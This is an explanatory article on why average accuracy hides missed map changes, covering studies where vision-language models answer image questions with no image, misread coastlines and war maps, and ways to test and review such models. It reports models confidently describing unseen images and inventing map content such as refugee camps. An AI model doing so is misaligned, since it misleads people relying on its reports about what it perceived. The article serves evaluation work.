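### How average accuracy hides missed changes

Suppose a mapping agency has 10,000 map tiles, and the coast has changed on 100 of them. The agency marks a point on each tile and asks a model whether the point is on land or in the sea. On the changed tiles, the point lies where land has become sea or sea has become land. If the model's answer differs from the agency's old map, the agency counts the answer as a reported change.

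If the model is right on 95% of the ordinary tiles and 20% of the changed ones, then:

accuracy = (9,900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.20) ÷ 10,000 = 94.25%

The model misses 80 of the 100 changes, even though its score looks good. It also reports 495 changes that never happened, so only about 4% of its reports are right. The next table compares this model with two invented alternatives.

| Method | Right on ordinary tiles | Right on changed tiles | Overall accuracy | Missed changes | False reports |
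|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 94.25% | 80 | 495 |
| Model B | 94% | 90% | 93.96% | 10 | 594 |
| Copying the old map | 100% | 0% | 99.00% | 100 | 0 |

Copying the old map gives the highest overall accuracy but finds no changes. Model B has the lowest accuracy, although it finds 70 more changes than Model A, with 99 more false reports. An agency that chose by overall accuracy would copy the old map, which is the wrong method unless false reports are very expensive.

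A random sample of 500 tiles would contain only about five changed tiles, too few to measure a model's accuracy on them reliably. Model A would get about one of the five right, and from that result, its true accuracy on changed tiles could be anywhere from about 4% to 62%.

### High scores without an image

Benchmarks can also hide the problem if models can answer the questions without the pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to models with no image attached. The questions covered 20 subjects, including medicine, geography and art. The researchers counted a "mirage" whenever a model answered without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing doubt.

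The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 did the counting, and any reply that it did not flag as doubtful counted as a mirage.

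When asked which major geographic features were visible in a satellite view, Gemini 3 Pro described Central America, with Lake Nicaragua, the Gulf of Panama and scattered clouds. In the mapping agency's case, a tile might fail to load while the prompt still names the place. The model could then describe the familiar coast without having received an image of it.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six existing benchmarks with the images removed. They report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. The table gives percentages for two of the models on three of the benchmarks. We calculated the no-image scores from the published numbers of correct answers.

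| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1, no images | GPT-5.1, images | Gemini 3 Pro, no images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 32.1 | 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 37.9 | 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 44.6 | 81.0 |

By these figures, GPT-5.1 kept 63% to 71% of its accuracy without images, but Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55%. Gemini 3 Pro's results on the first two benchmarks here contradict the study's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them. Still, both models did much better than guessing without images, so the text of the questions must often reveal the answer, or the questions must have been in the models' training data.

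The researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat all the large vision-language models tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Filtering out such questions is difficult. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. A control test in which the model is told the image is missing may therefore underestimate how well it can answer without one. They instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is lower than random guessing would score. The filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer,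 so this score is not a fair measure of the model's vision either. They advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

A smaller test replaced the images with blank ones instead of removing them. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues took 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, choosing ones they judged impossible to answer properly without the image. They asked each of four models every question ten times with the real image and ten times with a blank one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

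| Model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0 | 79.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7 | 81.3 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 55.3 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 5.6 |

Gemini's drop amounts to between one and two questions. Each question also came with a description of the patient, which was evidently enough in most cases. All four models sometimes described findings that weren't there, such as specific changes in a heart tracing when the picture was blank.

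Felizzi and colleagues suggest using GPT-4o where the image matters most, because its accuracy depended on the image more than the other models' did. But they also say that its score fell largely because it refused to answer when the picture was blank. Refusing was the right response, but it shows only that GPT-4o detected the blank picture, not that it reads real pictures better than the other models or would detect an unusual one.

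The models in both studies had no visual evidence, whereas an altered map contains evidence against the familiar answer. The studies mainly show that models can score high on a benchmark by using text and prior knowledge. This may be less of a problem for map benchmarks, since models in the MAPVERSE test could answer very few questions about names and counts when they were shown no map.

### Documented errors with coasts, copied maps and war maps

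The most direct evidence comes from coastal monitoring. In *Geometric Coastline Localization using Vision-Language Models*, Malik, Pfahringer and colleagues (2026) trained CoastlineVLM-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to trace coastlines in aerial photographs of New Zealand. The model outputs each coastline as a list of coordinates. The researchers compared it with U-Net, an established type of network that classifies each pixel, first on a region of New Zealand left out of the training and then on four sites in Australia.

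The table shows what percentage of points on the traced and true coastlines lay within a given distance of each other. The last column shows the largest error in each image, averaged over the images.

| Test area and method | Within 5 m | Within 10 m | Within 20 m | Largest error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, U-Net | 69.62 | 76.80 | 85.45 | 37.74 |
| New Zealand, CoastlineVLM-7B | 33.27 | 60.78 | 85.22 | 31.84 |
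| Australia, U-Net | 20.08 | 41.74 | 65.27 | 54.82 |
| Australia, CoastlineVLM-7B | 26.44 | 49.21 | 74.28 | 44.12 |

U-Net followed the New Zealand coast more closely than CoastlineVLM-7B did, but it lost more accuracy in Australia and did worse there. The Australian images came from drones, and the surveyors there defined the coast differently, so the new location is only one possible reason for the drop.

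Each image in this study shows a coast at one moment, so measuring erosion would require tracing the coast in two images from different times and comparing the lines. If a beach retreated by 5 meters, CoastlineVLM-7B's tracing errors would often be larger than the change, since about two thirds of the points in the New Zealand test were more than 5 meters off.

The study also gives a real example of average accuracy hiding rare failures. CoastlineVLM-7B had to identify what marked the coast in each of 522 photographs, such as the edge of the vegetation, a cliff or a built structure. It was right 90% of the time, but always answering "vegetation line" would have scored about 95%, because that was the correct answer for 495 of the photographs. On the 12 photographs where a built structure marked the coast, the model was right twice and answered "vegetation line" ten times.

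Malik and colleagues attribute this partly to the shortage of built structures in the training data and partly to the right label sometimes depending on more than appearance. Showing the model extra copies of the rare examples did not help, and overall accuracy on this question fell from 90% to 75%. Twelve photographs are too few to give a reliable error rate, but a monitoring agency would least want the standard answer for an unusual stretch of coast.

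Small differences also matter when scientists compare a copy of a published map with the original to check whether the map can be reproduced from its data. In *Assessing Map Reproducibility with Visual Question-Answering*, Koukouraki, Degbelo and Kray tested five models from early 2025 on pairs of maps that differed in one respect, such as orientation, symbols or legend. They asked six yes-or-no questions about each pair and counted an answer as correct only if the explanation was also free of errors.

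The models averaged between 73% and 86%. They did worst, at 63%, when asked whether the two maps showed the same data in the same positions. In one pair, the data points had moved by several pixels, and none of the models identified the shift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said the positions differed, but its only reason was a supposed difference in color distribution. All five models detected that a legend gave centimeters instead of millimeters.

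This was only one shifted map, and a shift of a few pixels tests fine vision more than prior knowledge. The way the researchers combined the answers is more worrying. Their trial tool counts a copy as successful if the model answers "yes" to more than half of the six questions. A copy with all its data in the wrong places could pass with five yes answers, even if the model answered every question correctly.

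The evidence on war maps is older and less systematic. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, describes an early trial in *Multimodal Generative AI Experiments*. It gave several maps of the war in Ukraine to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro Vision, both replaced long ago. On a map dated March 24, 2022, GPT-4 took the symbol for blockaded towns to mean towns under Russian control. Gemini reported refugee camps and roads open for travel, neither of which the map showed. The GDELT Project points out that an automated system could have passed the map on to people looking for a safe route.

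Gemini also described the map as showing a conflict between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists in the east. That description matches the war before February 2022 better than it matches the map, so Gemini may have relied on its training data instead of what the map showed. The trial did not test this, and most of its examples show models misreading legends or inventing content. A proper test would give a model maps from the same publisher on different dates and check whether it reports an earlier front line. The most useful result would be the model's score on maps from after its training data ends.

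### Plausible errors that need testing

Flood maps are similar to the erased peninsula example. If street names remain visible, the model might describe the streets as if they weren't flooded. The word "flood" in the prompt should make this less likely, though explicit warnings about altered pictures helped only slightly in earlier tests. Muddy water may also be hard to tell from bare ground. Malik and colleagues found that conventional networks often mistook the edge of muddy water for the coast, so flood mapping could have this problem with or without a vision-language model.

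A navigation system might follow a road it learned in training across a bridge that a new map shows as closed. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, but most of its tests used text instead of pictures. In one of these, GPT-5 planned routes on a grid of typed symbols with some unknown squares. It succeeded 93% of the time, and some of the failed routes moved diagonally, which the rules forbade. In a written fire scenario, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the emergency exit only 67% of the time; when it failed, it usually went for important documents instead. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the exit, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

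One of the tests did use pictures. The models received five frames from a walk or drive and had to identify which way the camera turned. Many tended to answer "right" whatever the frames showed, and GPT-5 scored 64%, where guessing would give about 50%. This default answer overrides or replaces the visual evidence, but it is unrelated to memory of a place. A test of navigation under changed conditions would need two maps that differ only in whether a road is open or closed.

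Historical objects could cause similar errors. A model cataloging a museum's photographs of old tools might name a modern tool with a similar shape because it is more common in the training data. GPT-5 showed a similar tendency toward certain countries in the test with misplaced flags. With old maps, a model might also describe today's coast instead of the one drawn. Museums can still use models for these tasks, since a cataloger can correct wrong labels, but they should test for such errors before processing a whole collection.

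### Testing on the user's own material

The mapping agency can measure the problem with a paired test on its own tiles, reporting accuracy separately for ordinary and altered tiles. If Model A got 10 of 50 altered tiles right, its true accuracy on such tiles would probably lie between 11% and 33%. Even 33% would be too low for finding changes, so 50 altered tiles would be enough to rule the model out for that task.

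The edits should add land as well as erase it, and match the size of the changes the agency cares about. Real changes from the agency's archive are better, because an edited coast may have an unnaturally sharp edge that reveals the edit. But archived changes are usually scarce, and a model may have learned about the older ones in training.

A third version of the test leaves out the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend this as a standard check, along with reporting the difference between scores with and without images. Testers should not tell the model that the image is missing, because that changes how it answers. A high score without the image means the questions are unsuitable. A low score does not show that the model reads the image well enough to notice a change, so this check cannot replace the paired test.

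The same idea can help during use. Asadi and colleagues report that, in a related study of heart images, a system that compared each answer with the answers to reworded questions and to the question without an image stopped producing mirages. The comparison would be harder to interpret on maps, because the answers with and without an image should agree for every ordinary map of a well-known coast. Agreement alone therefore doesn't reveal an error. A simple program that checks whether the image file arrived and isn't blank would catch failed uploads more reliably than asking the model.

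### Asking about the marked point first

Place names can lead a model to give the familiar answer, as happened when Vo and colleagues added the subjects' names to altered pictures. It may therefore help to ask whether the marked point is on land or in the sea before naming the place, and to crop out the title where possible. The gain may be small if the coast is easy to recognize without its name, as the subjects were in Alzahrani and colleagues' test.

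The order matters because a model that has already written "Cape Cod" may build on that name when it answers the question about the dot. A separate conversation for each question avoids this. The agency should also keep the answer about the dot as a separate result instead of feeding it back to the model for a final description, because models in the bluffbench experiments often rejected accurate descriptions given to them as text.

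Using a marker introduces errors, although Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer of them on closer views in the CartoMapQA test. A large marker on a close view should therefore help, but enlarged views did not help every model on altered pictures. Testing a few control points that are plainly inland or far out at sea would show whether the model can find the marker.

### Supplying the data behind the map

If the agency has the coordinates behind a map, it can give them to the model as text. Doing this raised most models' scores in the tests with anonymous counties. The coordinates must describe the same version of the coast as the image. An outdated file would support the familiar answer, and the earlier tests do not show whether the model would follow the file or the image.

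If the agency has good coordinates, it may not need the model for this question, because a short program can calculate exactly whether a point lies inside a land boundary. The model is more useful for describing the result or for reading scanned maps that have no underlying data, where the agency can't rely on coordinates.

### Combining a change detector with human review

A specialized detector is a sensible first choice for finding changes, because its developers can train and test it on pairs of images from different dates. The results from New Zealand and Australia give reason not to trust one outside the area where it was trained. Those results are for tracing coastlines, not detecting change, so the agency would have to measure a detector's performance itself.

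Suppose the agency has a detector that finds 90% of real changes and wrongly flags 3% of ordinary tiles. It runs the detector alongside Model A on the same 10,000 tiles. If their errors are independent, the results would be:

| Tile flagged by | Changed tiles | Ordinary tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | 15 |
| Detector only | 72 | 282 |
| Model A only | 2 | 480 |
| Neither | 8 | 9,123 |

The model and the detector disagree on 836 tiles. A person who checked all of them without error would find 74 changes, 72 of them among the 354 tiles that only the detector flagged. The 482 tiles that only the model flagged contain just two. When the model is this weak on changed tiles, reviewing every disagreement wastes most of the effort, so the reviewer should start with the detector's flags. With Model B, which finds 90% of changes, the tiles flagged only by the model would contain about nine changes,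 so they would be more worth checking.

Both methods miss eight changes, so reviewing their disagreements cannot find them. That number could be higher if the agency replaced the detector with another vision-language model, because two models that have learned the same coast may make the same mistake. Disagreement between models is more helpful when an image is missing. When asked about the same nonexistent photograph of a celestial object, three models gave different answers: Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

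Spot checks of unflagged tiles would rarely find missed changes, since a sample of 500 would have a less than even chance of containing one. Adding altered tiles with known answers to the normal work would give a better estimate of how many changes are missed, and would also test the reviewers. Models in the Italian test gave equally confident explanations for real and blank images, so reviewers should look at each tile before reading the model's description.
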